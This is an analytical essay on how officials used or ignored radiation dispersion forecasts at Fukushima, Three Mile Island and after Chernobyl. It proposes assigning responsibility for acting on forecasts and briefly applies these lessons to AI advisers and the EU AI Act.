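The manual called SPEEDI's output "basic information when deciding on protective measures such as evacuation of residents", in the Science Council of Japan's translation. Officials were to consider it together with measurements from emergency monitoring. The phrase "basic information" did not specify how an official should use a map to reach a decision, or what to do with a map that showed no real doses.

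Under the plan, two teams at the local headquarters, one for radiation and one for residents, would work out the evacuation zones mainly from the doses on SPEEDI's map. They would send their proposal to the prime minister, who would send the order to governors and mayors. Juraku notes that drills always had a SPEEDI result on the headquarters table. Because the procedure began with a source term, participants could compare the doses on the map with a limit. They did not practice using a map from which they could learn only a direction.

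The science ministry (MEXT) came close to admitting that nobody was responsible for acting on the forecasts. In a 2012 review of its own conduct, it conceded that the government had no plan for forecasts made without real release data. It also accepted that it had not led any discussion of how to use them, the Asahi Shimbun reported. A ministry could therefore do everything the emergency plan required and still leave the forecasts unused.

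Juraku asked his interviewees how SPEEDI came to have this role in the emergency plan, and all of them said they did not really know.

### The office that should have decided

The planned procedure depended on the local headquarters. After the earthquake, damaged roads and heavy traffic kept many of its staff away. The building lost power and telecommunications, and food, water and fuel ran short. Radiation then rose indoors, because the building had no filters to clean the incoming air, and the staff eventually had to leave. In February 2009, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had pointed out that radiation could rise inside the building, but the nuclear regulator, NISA, took no concrete steps to install filters, according to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations.

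The local headquarters also lacked legal authority. Under the emergency law, the prime minister, as head of the national headquarters, could delegate some of his powers to the head of the local one by formal notice, but the government never issued the notice. The local head still had to make decisions, including how to carry out evacuations, and did so as if the notice had been issued.

The missing notice probably made little difference to the forecasts, since he acted without it. Losing the headquarters mattered more, because it was the one place where the plan put people who read SPEEDI maps in the same building as people who planned evacuations. The inquiry thought that the national headquarters or NISA should have taken over giving residents the results. But no rule clearly said who should take over, and nobody at either body thought to do it.

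A second meeting point, in Tokyo, also failed. Senior officials from the ministries were supposed to gather in the crisis centre in the basement of the Prime Minister's Office, pool their information and agree on advice. But the ministers made their decisions on the fifth floor, and the officials downstairs could hardly find out what the ministers were discussing. On 12 March, NISA's forecast for the venting of Unit 1 reached the officials in the basement but not the ministers.

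Responsibility became even less clear from 16 March, when MEXT and the NSC misunderstood each other about who was now in charge of SPEEDI. Each agency could run the model and expect the other to publish the results.

### Broken links or missing duties

A simpler explanation is that the earthquake broke the communications. On this view, if the line from the reactors had kept working, ERSS would have produced a source term, the maps would have shown doses, and officials would have followed the procedure they had practised. The lack of a plan for unit-release forecasts would then not have mattered.

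Nobody can rule this out, but it is true only if ERSS could have predicted the release from an out-of-control reactor. In *Structural Ignorance of Expertise in Nuclear Safety Controversies* (2021), Sugawara and Juraku doubt that any system can. Engineers can estimate roughly when the pressure in a containment vessel will reach its design limit, but not when or how the vessel will fail. It may hold well past the limit and then rupture, or it may leak through a seal for hours, which relieves the pressure and may prevent a rupture. If Sugawara and Juraku are right, a procedure that cannot start without a source term will often fail in a severe accident, even with every cable intact.

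Officials also failed to act on some information that did reach them, which fits the view that nobody was responsible for acting better than the view that broken links were the main problem. MEXT, NISA and the NSC had the hourly maps from the first evening and did nothing with them. The American aircraft measurements, which did not depend on an assumed release rate, also had no visible effect on the protection of residents for days.

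Some communications broke down because nobody was responsible for them. Staff at NISA's emergency centre knew that reports from the plant were reaching them slowly. TEPCO was using a teleconference system heavily, but the Investigation Committee found that NISA's staff did not think of setting up a terminal for it and did not send anyone to TEPCO's head office to collect information.

I find a comparison between the prefecture's monitoring centre and the ministries in Tokyo more persuasive than any of this. The centre had a worse connection than any of the ministries, yet it used the one forecast it received by email to plan measurements. Planning measurements was its job, and the national guideline on monitoring covered forecasts without a source term. This is only one office in one emergency, and planning a measurement is a much easier decision than evacuating a town, but it is the result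 one would expect if duties mattered more than the quality of the connection.

Missing duties only partly explain why nobody acted on the forecasts. Officials evidently could improvise when they saw a need. On the first night, ministers ignored the manual and ordered people out of a circle around the plant without waiting for a calculation, and the local head acted on powers he did not formally have. The inquiry found that officials thought a map without a source term was useless for evacuation, which helps explain why nobody improvised with the forecasts. If someone had had a duty to respond to them, that person would at least have had to defend this belief.

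### Why Japan went from reliance to a ban

Sugawara and Juraku want to explain more than the failure of March 2011. They think the same wish led Japan to write a plan that relied heavily on a computer model and, a few years later, led the NRA to exclude that model from evacuation decisions altogether.

Whether to evacuate a town is partly a political choice. Someone has to weigh a radiation dose against the deaths that a hurried evacuation will cause, under great uncertainty, and take the blame afterwards. A real-time model seems to remove that responsibility, because an evacuation ordered when the computed dose passes a limit appears to follow from science rather than from anyone's choice. *Post-Fukushima Controversy on “SPEEDI” System* describes a public belief that "scientific prediction" of this kind can protect society from disasters.

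People who want a model to replace judgement reject it completely when it doesn't remove the uncertainty. They also lose the option of having specialists interpret the forecast for an official who then decides. In *Structural Ignorance in Nuclear Safety and Emergency Preparedness Controversies*, Juraku and Sugawara (2019) link the wish to automate decisions to distrust of experts and government, and to the threat of criminal liability. They write that after the disaster, no actor would or could take responsibility for a decision.

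In interviews, dispersion modellers and nuclear safety specialists agreed on the main points about SPEEDI. Juraku had expected them to disagree, since the modellers generally wanted to use it and the safety specialists did not. Both groups thought that a good source term would not be available in an emergency, so SPEEDI could not predict doses live. They thought modellers could usefully run several scenarios to judge how large a response might be necessary, fill gaps in the measurements and prepare for the worst case. They also insisted that someone who understood the model's limits had to advise the prime minister or governor on what the results meant.

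So neither group believed in the system that the plan assumed. The experts typically excused such shortcomings by calling an arrangement "better than nothing" or a "first step". But Juraku shaped these interviews years after the accident, when an expert could easily say that the flaw had been obvious. Documented warnings to the government from the same people before 2011 would be much stronger evidence.

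Other parts of the argument are more speculative. Juraku presents public distrust only as a possible source of the pressure for automation, and interviews with insiders cannot show what the public wanted. The two authors also go too far when they write that the NRA never explained in detail why forecasts were useless. Its 2014 decision gave reasons, and its secretariat later compared the forecasts with measured dose rates, although neither was the public debate they had in mind.

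The circular zones and fixed triggers that replaced SPEEDI also let officials avoid deciding during an emergency, but an evacuation order prepared in advance gets people out sooner. This can be sensible if somebody has made the decision carefully beforehand and is willing to answer for it.

### Four places to put the authority

The table compares four arrangements. The entries are judgements based on the record of 2011 and the rules that followed, because nobody has tested the arrangements side by side.

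| Who decides | Speed | Who answers for the result | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leader | Slow if staff must first agree on a briefing | An elected politician | Information stops on its way up, and orders reach towns without local detail |
| Local official | Fast for routes and departure times | A mayor or governor whom residents can vote out | No specialist at hand; neighbouring towns get in each other's way |
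| Technical agency | Fast if it has staff on duty day and night | Specialists whom nobody elected | Waits for better data, or attends to radiation and neglects other harm |
| Rule fixed in advance | Fastest | Whoever wrote the rule, perhaps years earlier | Meets a situation that its authors did not foresee |

Each weakness was present at Fukushima. Evacuation orders from the Prime Minister's Office did not reach all the towns promptly, and they were so vague that local governments had to find destinations and organise the journey themselves. Namie's mayor did this on 15 March, relying mainly on television for news about the reactors. The NSC had the expertise he lacked but could only advise, and it published its first dose map twelve days into the accident. It might not have acted faster even with the power to give orders, because it was worried about having data from only three places.

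Fixed rules avoid most of these delays, but somebody still has to issue the order. Japan rehearsed this in November 2026, in a three-day drill in which a simulated earthquake disabled the cooling system of a reactor at the Tomari plant in Hokkaido. The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, declared a nuclear emergency on the second day (Jiji Press, 2026, *Japan Holds Nuclear Disaster Drill Simulating Tomari Plant Accident*). A rule can make such a declaration nearly automatic, but unless it also names a deputy, it cannot help if the leader is unreachable or the message about the reactor never arrives.

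The arrangements suit different decisions. Leaving the area nearest the plant is urgent and depends on the reactor, so a fixed rule works well. Local officials know which road floods and which school has a kitchen, so they should probably choose routes and destinations. Deciding when people 20 km away can leave their houses is harder, because reducing their exposure to radiation can increase other harm. There is time to take advice on that decision, so a specialist should advise and a politician should be accountable for it.

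Hideaki Masaoka, an official of the NRA's secretariat, proposed a similar division in a written reply to Juraku's lecture. He was giving a personal opinion and had never worked on emergency measures outside a plant. He would keep the present rules for the first evacuation and consider forecasts only for later steps, such as moving people who are sheltering within 30 km or protecting people further out. Specialists would first have to agree in writing how to get from a forecast to a recommendation. He argued that calling a forecast "reference information" without saying how to use it amounts to deciding nothing.

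### Local discretion since 2016

Japan's policy has this defect. The National Governors' Association wanted to keep using forecasts, and on 11 March 2016 a council of ministers replied that the NRA would not use them to indicate a direction for evacuation. The state would not, however, prevent local governments from consulting dispersion calculations when they told residents which route to take and where to go. Local governments would do so on their own judgement and responsibility, and would consider the forecast along with the state of the plant, the roads and the weather. The ministers also offered technical help with calculations for plans made in advance.

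Five days later the NRA declared such calculations unreliable, so a governor who uses one goes against the national regulator's published view. If the forecast is right, nobody will notice the dose that some residents avoided, but if it is wrong, the governor will have sent people under the plume despite the regulator's warning. A governor who ignores forecasts runs no comparable risk, because the national rules do not call for them.

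These incentives help explain why many local officials told Sugawara and Juraku that they could not use SPEEDI without formal national endorsement. They also doubted that they could justify such a decision to residents. The practical obstacles were just as large, because the NRA stopped paying for the system and the prefectural offices no longer had terminals. *Structural Ignorance of Expertise in Nuclear Safety Controversies* concluded that by 2021 the communities around the plants were allowed to use SPEEDI but had no means of doing so.

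The Science Council of Japan calls this an "abnormal situation" in which the NRA has not met its responsibilities to local governments and citizens, citing two provisions of the emergency law. The council calls for one national rule. The NRA could reply that it already has one, which excludes forecasts, and that the ministers created the confusion. That reply would be fair but incomplete, because a resident of Hokkaido or Fukui still cannot know whether the governor will look at a forecast, and neither body has taken steps to resolve the contradiction.

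### How France separates advice from decision

France has a forecasting system much like SPEEDI and assigns the missing job to someone. Juraku describes this arrangement based on fieldwork at IRSN, the institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety.

In an emergency, IRSN opened a technical centre under a crisis director. One unit analysed how the accident was developing inside the plant, and another calculated where the radioactive material would go and what doses it would cause. The two worked in neighbouring rooms, so a modeller could walk next door and ask whether a release at 15:00 was plausible. In Japan in 2011, a different organisation was responsible for each of the reactor data, the dispersion model and the expert advice.

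The people who had developed the French model also ran it and gave the advice. They had to send a written recommendation of protective actions with each map. Both went to the nuclear regulator, the interior ministry, other ministries and the prefect, who represents the national government in each French department. The recipients then decided what to do.

Under such a rule, NISA would have had to recommend a response when circulating its map of 06:51 on 15 March, which showed iodine settling to the northwest. A modeller might have advised keeping people northwest of the plant indoors from midday and holding back anyone who planned to drive that way. The advice could have been wrong, or an official could have rejected it, but either would have been better than circulating the map with no recommendation.

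IRSN was similarly careful with OPAL, a separate, simpler planning program that local committees could use to explore how different accidents might affect their area in the long run. Although the program's full name avoids the word "prediction", people mistook its scenarios for predictions, so IRSN restricted it to registered users instead of opening it to the public.

Canada separates advice from decisions in another way. A section of its nuclear safety commission follows the accident hour by hour and runs RASCAL, the American program. The section's findings go to the head of the emergency centre, then to a vice-president, and then to the commission's president. The senior officials are meant to consider the whole course of the accident and the available measures, and the calculation does not dictate their choice. Each extra level also adds delay and another point where a message may not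 be passed on.

Sugawara and Juraku decline to rate how well prepared these countries are, and no severe accident has tested either arrangement. The obvious weakness of the French one is that a prefect with no training in dispersion modelling will find it hard to reject a firm recommendation from a national institute, so the specialists may in effect make the decision. In January 2025 France merged IRSN with its nuclear regulator, which shortens the chain of advice further but leaves the prefect with fewer independent opinions.

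### What the new Disaster Management Agency covers

Japan could have used its latest reorganisation to settle who is responsible. On 2 November 2026 it launched a Disaster Management Agency to direct preparation and response across ministries. The agency took over the Cabinet Office's disaster management division and is expanding its staff from about 220 to about 350, according to Xinhua's *Japan launches national disaster management agency* (2026).

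The government's bill to establish the agency, *防災庁設置法* (2026), leaves matters that concern only nuclear disaster preparedness out of the agency's planning and coordinating duties. That work stays with the Cabinet Office, whose founding law, as reprinted in a correction to the accompanying bill, makes it responsible for countermeasures against nuclear disasters.

The word "only" leaves an overlap, because an earthquake that damages a reactor is also a natural disaster. The agency would presumably organise shelters and supplies for the same people whom the nuclear authorities were telling to stay indoors or leave. In her speech at the agency's launch, Takaichi asked its staff to watch for gaps between ministries, but she did not mention nuclear accidents (Prime Minister's Office, *防災庁発足式*, 2026). The 2025 report of the panel that advised on the agency's design did not mention them either,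 according to a keyword search by Usuda, a panel member (*防災庁に関する最新動向*, 2026).

The bill does contain a power that would have been useful in 2011. The minister for disaster management can make a recommendation to another ministry, which must give it full respect, and can then demand a report on what the ministry did about it. Xinhua points out that there is no penalty for ignoring a recommendation, but a ministry that has to report its response can no longer drop the matter without saying so. The duties this power supports do not include purely nuclear matters.

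### A recipient, a deadline and a default

The same problem can arise with any automated adviser, including one built on a language model. A hospital, a grid operator or a ministry may install a system that produces good warnings without making anyone responsible for acting on them. Three provisions would solve most of this problem.

The first is a named person on duty, with a deputy, who receives the forecasts and either has the authority to act or can directly contact someone who does. A distribution list is not enough. SPEEDI's maps went to four national bodies, and each could assume that another was dealing with them.

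The recipient also needs a duty to accept, change or reject the advice within a set time and to record a reason. Rejection has to remain acceptable, or the duty will push people to rely too heavily on the forecasts. The duty should apply only when the advice changes in a way that matters, for instance when a forecast plume first turns towards a town where people are outdoors. By the time of the order to stay indoors on 15 March, the Technology Center had produced about 90 hourly maps, and the agencies were also ordering dozens of special runs. An official who had to answer every one would soon have stopped taking the duty seriously.

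Finally, a default action has to take effect if no answer comes. Suppose the recipient of NISA's map on 15 March had been given 30 minutes to respond, and the default had been to tell people northwest of the plant to go indoors. Without a response, the message would have gone out at 07:21. The government's actual order for people 20 to 30 km from the plant to stay indoors came at 11:00, more than three and a half hours later. The default should do little harm if the forecast is wrong, so it could be sheltering for an afternoon but not evacuating a hospital, and it should expire unless someone renews it.

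A default leaves the decision to the machine whenever people are silent, so whoever approves the default must answer for the consequences, as the author of a fixed rule does. Language models complicate the French solution too. IRSN's written recommendation was valuable because a specialist had thought about the map and took responsibility for the advice. A language model can attach a fluent recommendation to any map in seconds, and the recipient may be unable to tell whether any specialist has read it, so the advice should carry the name of one who has.

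The EU's AI Act partly addresses who should be responsible. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

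Whether a system that advises on evacuations counts as high-risk is uncertain. A traditional dispersion model like SPEEDI uses equations that its designers wrote, so it probably is not an AI system under the Act. A system that learned from data or used a language model would be an AI system, but it would count as high-risk only if its purpose appeared on the Act's list or it formed a safety component of certain regulated products. The list includes systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities among them, and safety components in the supply of electricity. A tool that decided which town got the first ambulances would fit the first description, but one that only advised a governor which road to close might fit neither.

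These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 is mainly meant to keep people from trusting a machine too much. It ensures that the overseer can ignore an output, which Japanese officials were already fully free to do in March 2011. It sets no deadline for responding to a warning and does not specify what should happen if nobody responds.

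## Cases in which officials trusted calculations too much

Officials sometimes treat doubtful forecasts as facts, as those who withhold them may fear. In 1979, American regulators recommended an evacuation near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant because a rough calculation happened to match a measurement of something else. In 2011, the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 km away from Fukushima, partly because of computer runs based on releases that its staff had assumed. In 1986, the British government expected restrictions on sheep after the Chernobyl accident to last three weeks, but some lasted 26 years.

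### An exact match at Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979 and badly damaged the fuel in one reactor. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny later reconstructed the confusion of 30 March, and Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* reprints the commission's account.

The plant stored radioactive gas from its cooling water in two tanks. Staff at the headquarters of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worried that the tanks would fill and their relief valves would then open, letting gas escape continuously. On the evening of 29 March, Lake Barrett, a section leader there, helped calculate how fast the gas would come out.

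At 07:10 the next morning James Floyd, a supervisor at the plant, ordered gas to be moved from another part of the system into one of the tanks. He knew the pipework leaked, but he thought the transfer was necessary because high pressure was keeping cooling water from flowing where it should. He then asked for a helicopter to measure what had escaped. At 08:01 it recorded 1,200 millirem per hour (12 millisieverts per hour) about 40 metres above the reactor's vent stack.

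Shortly before 09:00, someone told Barrett that the tanks had filled, which was untrue. He briefed senior officials, who asked what his release rate would mean for people outside the plant. He calculated on the spot, without running a computer forecast, that it would produce 1,200 millirem per hour at ground level. Within "maybe 10 or 15 seconds", he testified, someone in the room said that Three Mile Island had reported a reading of 1,200 millirem per hour.

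The officials did not know whether the reading came from the ground or the air, from inside or outside the plant, or what had caused it, and they did not check. Harold Denton, who headed reactor regulation, told his colleague Harold Collins to notify Pennsylvania that the NRC's senior staff recommended an evacuation. Collins apparently chose the distance himself and advised evacuating people up to 10 miles (16 km) downwind of the plant.

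If the figure of 12 millisieverts per hour had been right, officials would have had good reason to act, because someone outdoors would have reached the lower end of today's American guideline for evacuation in 50 minutes.

People were too impressed by how exact the match was. Suppose Barrett's method was accurate to within a factor of three, so that gas from the tanks would have produced a reading between 400 and 3,600, while an unrelated leak could have produced anything from 100 to 10,000. If the possible readings are spread evenly over each range on a logarithmic scale, a reading of 1,200 is only about twice as likely if the tanks were venting as if they were not. A reading of 600 or 3,000 would have been equally good evidence.

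The helicopter's position just above the stack removed even this modest support. Gas is most concentrated there, and the wind dilutes it many times over before it reaches anyone's house, so a reading of 1,200 suggested a far lower dose rate on the ground outside the plant.

The recommendation spread quickly. At 09:25 the head of Pennsylvania's emergency agency told Kevin Molloy, who ran emergency planning for one of the counties, to expect an evacuation order in five minutes. Molloy alerted the fire departments within 10 miles and warned residents over the radio.

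The recommendation to evacuate also met resistance from people who could check it. Thomas Gerusky, the state's head of radiation protection, had heard the figure of 1,200, but a call to an NRC official at the plant strengthened his view that nobody needed to leave. He could not reach the governor by telephone, so he went to the governor's office to argue against an evacuation. Charles Gallina, an NRC official at the plant, learned of the recommendation from an upset employee whose wife had heard it. He checked the readings on and off the site and tried to get headquarters to withdraw the recommendation. Shortly after 10:00 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, assured the governor that no evacuation was necessary, and at about 11:40 he apologised for his staff's mistake.

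The error therefore lasted little more than an hour. Everyone involved had the same figure, but the officials who believed it were at headquarters, where communications with the plant had been poor from the start. Collins testified that people at headquarters wondered whether the plant's staff would do the right thing in time. The headquarters officials already feared a large release and had almost nothing to compare the figure with.

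The effects of Barrett's figure lasted through the day. That morning, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised everyone within 10 miles to stay indoors. At midday he advised pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave, after Hendrie said he would move his own family in that situation "because we don't know what is going to happen". That reason did not depend on Barrett's figure, but the morning's confusion had made the danger seem more immediate. Many residents left on their own. The counties had plans to move about 25,000 people living within 5 miles, but by late that night they were trying to plan for 650,000 people, 13 hospitals and a prison.

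The reading also caused trouble at the company's press conference, where vice-president John Herbein announced that an aircraft had measured 300 to 350 millirem per hour. Reporters had heard a figure of 1,200, which Herbein did not know about. Many already suspected the company of lying, and he became irritable when they pressed him. Neither figure meant much without the location and altitude of the measurement.

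### The computer runs behind the American advice for Fukushima

On 16 March 2011 the NRC recommended that Americans within 50 miles (80 km) of the Fukushima plant leave. The US embassy issued the instruction on 17 March, Japanese time, according to Callen and Homma's *Lessons Learned in Protection of the Public*. The Japanese government had evacuated people within 20 km and told those between 20 and 30 km to stay indoors.

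The NRC knew very little about the reactors. The Japan Times' *Transcripts sketch out NRC's 3/11 confusion* (2012) reports that the agency depended heavily on TEPCO's news releases and the media. "We're dying in a sea of silence here," William Ruland, an NRC official, said on a conference call. SPEEDI maps had begun to reach the agency's operations centre, but they contained no source term.

Staff at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used assumptions in place of missing information when they ran RASCAL, the agency's dose-projection program. Senator Jim Webb later asked what assumptions lay behind the agency's advice, and the NRC (2011) sent him the printouts of two runs.

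One run, made in the early hours of 15 March in Washington, covered only Unit 2. Staff assumed that the core lost its cooling water at midnight and never regained it, that the containment failed completely, and that nothing filtered the release. The modelled release occurred 10 metres above the ground over 10 hours and totalled 170 million curies, or about 6×10¹⁸ Bq.

The other run, nearly a day later, combined several units. Staff assumed damage to about 30% of the fuel in Units 2 and 3 and to all the fuel in Unit 4's storage pool. They modeled these as a single oversized reactor, raising its power and giving it 917 fuel assemblies instead of 550. In this simulation, 210 million curies, or about 8×10¹⁸ Bq, escaped over 15 hours.

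The table shows the highest total dose that RASCAL projected at each distance, converted to millisieverts. The dose includes exposure from the passing cloud, inhaled material and four days on contaminated ground.

| Distance from the plant | Unit 2 run | Combined run |
|---|---|---|
| 16 km | 950 mSv | 140 mSv |
| 32 km | 630 mSv | 130 mSv |
| 48 km | 370 mSv | 110 mSv |
| 80 km | 81 mSv | 99 mSv |

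The combined run had a larger release but gave a dose at 16 km about seven times lower. Its wind was stronger, it had no rain, and the fuel had two more days to decay. The two columns show how much a projected dose depends on the assumed start time of the release.

At 80 km, both runs still gave doses eight to ten times the guideline's lower limit of 10 millisieverts. The staff had set both runs to end at 50 miles (80 km), so the table stops at the same distance as the boundary. The results don't show that the danger ended there, and in the combined run the dose was falling so slowly that a longer calculation would have justified a larger circle.

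The wind data on the printouts make the circle look even odder. Throughout the combined run's 15 hours, the wind came from between west-northwest and north-northwest, which would have carried the plume out over the Pacific, so the 99 millisieverts at 80 km would have been over open sea. In the Unit 2 run, the wind came mostly from the north and would have carried the plume roughly south along the coast. Neither plume headed northwest toward the hills of Namie and Iitate, where the heaviest contamination had already settled.

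The NRC told Webb that its models had used "Actual Observations" of the weather. The printouts do have that label, but they mark the weather for every hour of both releases as a forecast.

The NRC's advice could still reasonably cover a circular area, because the agency could not know which way the wind would blow during any future release. But the radius depended on the release its staff assumed, and they had deliberately chosen a severe one.

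### The belief that the Unit 4 pool was dry

Nuclear plants store used fuel in deep pools of water. If a pool drains, the fuel can overheat and release radioactive material outside the reactor's containment. On 16 March, the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told lawmakers that there was "no water in the spent-fuel pool" at Unit 4, according to a press summary that the NRC circulated. The Japan Times reported that one official thought the pool's walls had "crumbled".

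They were probably wrong. Bill Borchardt, the NRC's executive director for operations, later told the commissioners that it was unlikely the pool "ever went completely dry". eNews Park Forest reported this and also that Jaczko told a congressional committee that concern about the pool had been a factor in the advice.

The mistake about the pool made less difference to the calculated distance than it might seem, because the Unit 2 run left the pool out and still gave 81 millisieverts at 80 km. Both runs depended on the assumption that a containment had failed completely, and correcting the belief about the pool would not have changed that assumption.

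The staff had also assumed that Japanese pools held as much radioactive material as similar American ones. Randy Sullivan, an NRC emergency specialist, told an advisory panel in April 2011 that this had turned out to be untrue (6abc, *NRC: US 50-mile evacuation based on assumptions*, 2011).

### How hypothetical runs read once published

The NRC's (2011) press release announcing the advice included two sets of computer calculations "used to support" it. The printouts include a warning that the results "may not be representative of an actual release", but in the press release the agency did not describe the modelled releases as hypothetical. The NRC wrote that it takes account of the weather, the wind and "the status of the problem at the reactors", so a reader could easily conclude that it knew what that status was.

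The NRC's spokesman, David McIntyre, explained the calculation better when Time magazine asked about it, stressing that the team had no precise data on releases and was using four hypothetical reactors to represent the real ones. But people who read only the press release saw a table of very high doses with the name Fukushima at the top, and advice that covered four times the distance of the Japanese evacuation.

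The science ministry's leaders in Tokyo had faced a similar choice the day before, over SPEEDI maps that assumed releases of 10¹⁸ Bq of iodine and 10¹⁹ Bq of noble gas. The NRC's Unit 2 run assumed about 7×10¹⁷ Bq of iodine-131 and 3×10¹⁸ Bq of xenon-133, the main noble gas. Although the two governments had assumed accidents of broadly similar size, the US government published its figures with a recommendation to evacuate, while Japan's kept its maps inside the ministry.

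The distance soon became a point of debate in American politics. NIRS's *Briefing Paper on Emergency Preparedness at U.S. Nuclear Reactors*, by a group that campaigns against nuclear power, points out that about 120 million Americans live within 50 miles of a nuclear plant, while the NRC requires evacuation planning for only 10 miles. The group treated the advice for Japan as evidence that the American zones were too small. The challenge is fair, because the NRC had said it would give the same advice at home, but a distance calculated by assuming total failure cannot show how far a typical accident would reach.

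### Whether the advice was prudent

In its letter to Webb, the NRC defended evacuation to 50 miles as "a prudent course of action" given how little it knew, and said it would have done the same in the United States. Its internal conversations support the second claim. According to Bloomberg's *Wider U.S. Evacuation at Fukushima Supported in NRC Transcripts* (2012), Borchardt told Jaczko on 16 March, "If this happened in the U.S., we would go out to 50 miles." Admiral Kirkland Donald, who headed the American naval reactor programme, agreed.

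The NRC also argued that events had proved it right. By June 2011 Japan had considerably raised its estimate of the release and extended protective actions well beyond 20 km, and the cores of Units 1 to 3 turned out to be badly damaged. In 2012, NRC officials maintained that their assessment of the radioactivity released had been substantially correct.

Dose estimates on land provide one check on the Unit 2 run. The Japanese estimate for two weeks outdoors in the worst-affected places beyond 30 km was 28 millisieverts. At 32 km, the run projected 320 millisieverts in four days from contaminated ground alone, more than eleven times as much in less than a third of the time. This comparison is a fair test of what the run implied for people, but a poor one of the total amount released, because much of the real release went out to sea.

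The combined run projected 34 millisieverts from the ground at 32 km, close to the Japanese estimate, but for a plume blowing out to sea in dry weather. The real dose came from a plume that rain brought down to the northwest. Counting this agreement as a success for the model would repeat the mistake made in Barrett's briefing. People did need to leave an area northwest of the plant, outside the Japanese evacuation zone, but neither run had identified that area.

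The advice is easiest to defend for the Americans who received it, since they could usually leave northern Japan by car or train and lost little if the precaution proved unnecessary. The same order to the whole population would have covered sixteen times the area of the 20 km zone, though about half of each area was sea. RASCAL calculates radiation doses but not deaths caused by the evacuation itself, so its runs alone could not justify Borchardt's confidence that the NRC would do the same in the United States.

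### Three weeks for the Cumbrian sheep

On 2 and 3 May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on the hills of northern and western Britain. Tests in June showed raised levels in the wetter areas, where sheep might soon go to market. Ministers banned the movement and slaughter of sheep from affected parts of England and Wales for 21 days (Hansard, 1986).

The 21-day period was based on sound biology. Once lambs stop eating caesium, they excrete it so quickly that the concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days. About 30% remains after 21 days, so a lamb with 3,000 Bq per kilogram would drop to about 890, below the limit of 1,000 for sale.

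The condition about eating failed. If contaminated grass keeps adding caesium, the concentration A after t days is:

A(t) = A₀ × 2^(−t/12) + 17.3 × I × (1 − 2^(−t/12))

Here A₀ is the starting concentration and I is the amount the grass adds each day, in becquerels per kilogram of meat. The 17.3 is 12 days divided by the natural logarithm of 2. With I at zero, the formula gives the three-week forecast. If the grass adds 80 a day, the same lamb is still at about 1,870 after 21 days, and waiting longer only brings it down to about 1,400.

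The scientists expected I to drop close to zero because caesium binds tightly to soil and stays out of new grass. Their evidence came from lowland soils rich in clay. The soil on the Cumbrian fells is mostly acid and peaty, with little clay to hold the caesium. Roots kept taking it up, sheep kept eating it, and their droppings returned some of it to the ground.

After the three weeks ended, the government made the ban indefinite on 24 July. But into the next year it still hoped that the soil would bind the caesium. In April 1987 the agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, reported on vegetation that scientists had taken from the restricted area and cut twice under simulated spring conditions. He told parliament that the upland soils were "not binding caesium as efficiently as lowland soils" and that the plants' root mat held more available caesium than his ministry had hoped (Hansard, 1987).

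Hansard (1988) records that 86% of the sheep monitored in the restricted parts of north Wales were below the limit by January 1988, but that the government still needed research on peat before it could estimate how long the restrictions would last. A landowners' group in the region had already suggested 30 years.

The landowners predicted how long the restrictions would last much more accurately than the scientists had in 1986. Scotland's restrictions lasted almost 25 years, according to Nuclear Monitor, and the last ones in England and Wales ended in 2012. Farmers who wanted to sell sheep from a restricted area had to have each animal tested with a radiation monitor held against its body. Sheep that failed were marked with dye and restricted for another three months, according to the Food Standards Agency.

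The sociologist Brian Wynne studied how Cumbrian farmers responded to the official advice. His paper *Misunderstood misunderstanding* argues that people accept scientific claims largely according to how far they trust the institutions that make them, and that this trust depends on their relationships and sense of identity. On this view, a farmer who rejected the next official figure might have understood the science well and remembered the failed three-week forecast. *The science of the lambs* quotes, from Wynne's work, a local representative of the National Farmers' Union who welcomed a change of tone: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

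Getting a three-week ban wrong was less serious than getting an evacuation wrong, and continued testing kept the most contaminated meat off the market. But farmers planned around a date that the evidence did not support. Anyone could have discovered this in June 1986 by asking which soils the research came from.

### Withholding the number or checking it

These cases partly justify the fear that officials will act on a number uncritically, as those at NRC headquarters did within minutes in 1979. But secrecy would also have kept the numbers from the people who corrected them. Gerusky and Gallina could challenge the evacuation at Three Mile Island because they learned what headquarters believed and had their own access to the readings. Webb could ask about the assumptions behind the 80 km advice because the NRC had published it and cited the calculations in support. In Cumbria, the assumption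 about soil did more harm the longer nobody examined it.

The mistakes themselves were different, and so are the checks that would have caught them. An AI adviser could repeat each one.

**False confirmation** occurred at Three Mile Island, where officials treated a measurement of one thing as proof of a calculation about another. An AI system that searches for evidence can make this mistake on a much larger scale. Suppose it estimates a dose rate of 1,200 and looks through 200 unrelated readings, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100 to 10,000. About four will fall within 5% of its estimate by chance. The system may also find a news report that repeats its own earlier figure and present the report as a second source.

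The safeguard is to record where, when and at what height someone took a reading, and what it measured, before anyone compares it with the estimate. The system should also be required to list the readings that disagree with the estimate. Better instruments would help, and the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) calls for ones that can measure a plume's width and its iodine and caesium, whichever way the wind carries it. Even with such instruments, dose predictions will probably remain significantly uncertain, according to the report.

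The danger in the American runs was that people would read a worst case as a prediction. The staff who made the runs knew they had assumed a total failure, but that assumption became harder to see each time someone passed the result on. A language model that condenses a long technical document for a minister could easily keep "81 millisieverts at 80 km" and leave out the assumption that containment had failed. It can also produce a frightening scenario in seconds for anyone who asks what could go wrong, and the reader may not know that the scenario is frightening because of how the question was asked.

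An official can guard against this by asking for a second run with a less severe release, and for the distance at which the dose in each run falls below the guideline. In both of the NRC's runs, the dose was still above the guideline at 80 km, where the calculation stopped. An official who knew this would have understood that the size of the circle was still a matter of judgement.

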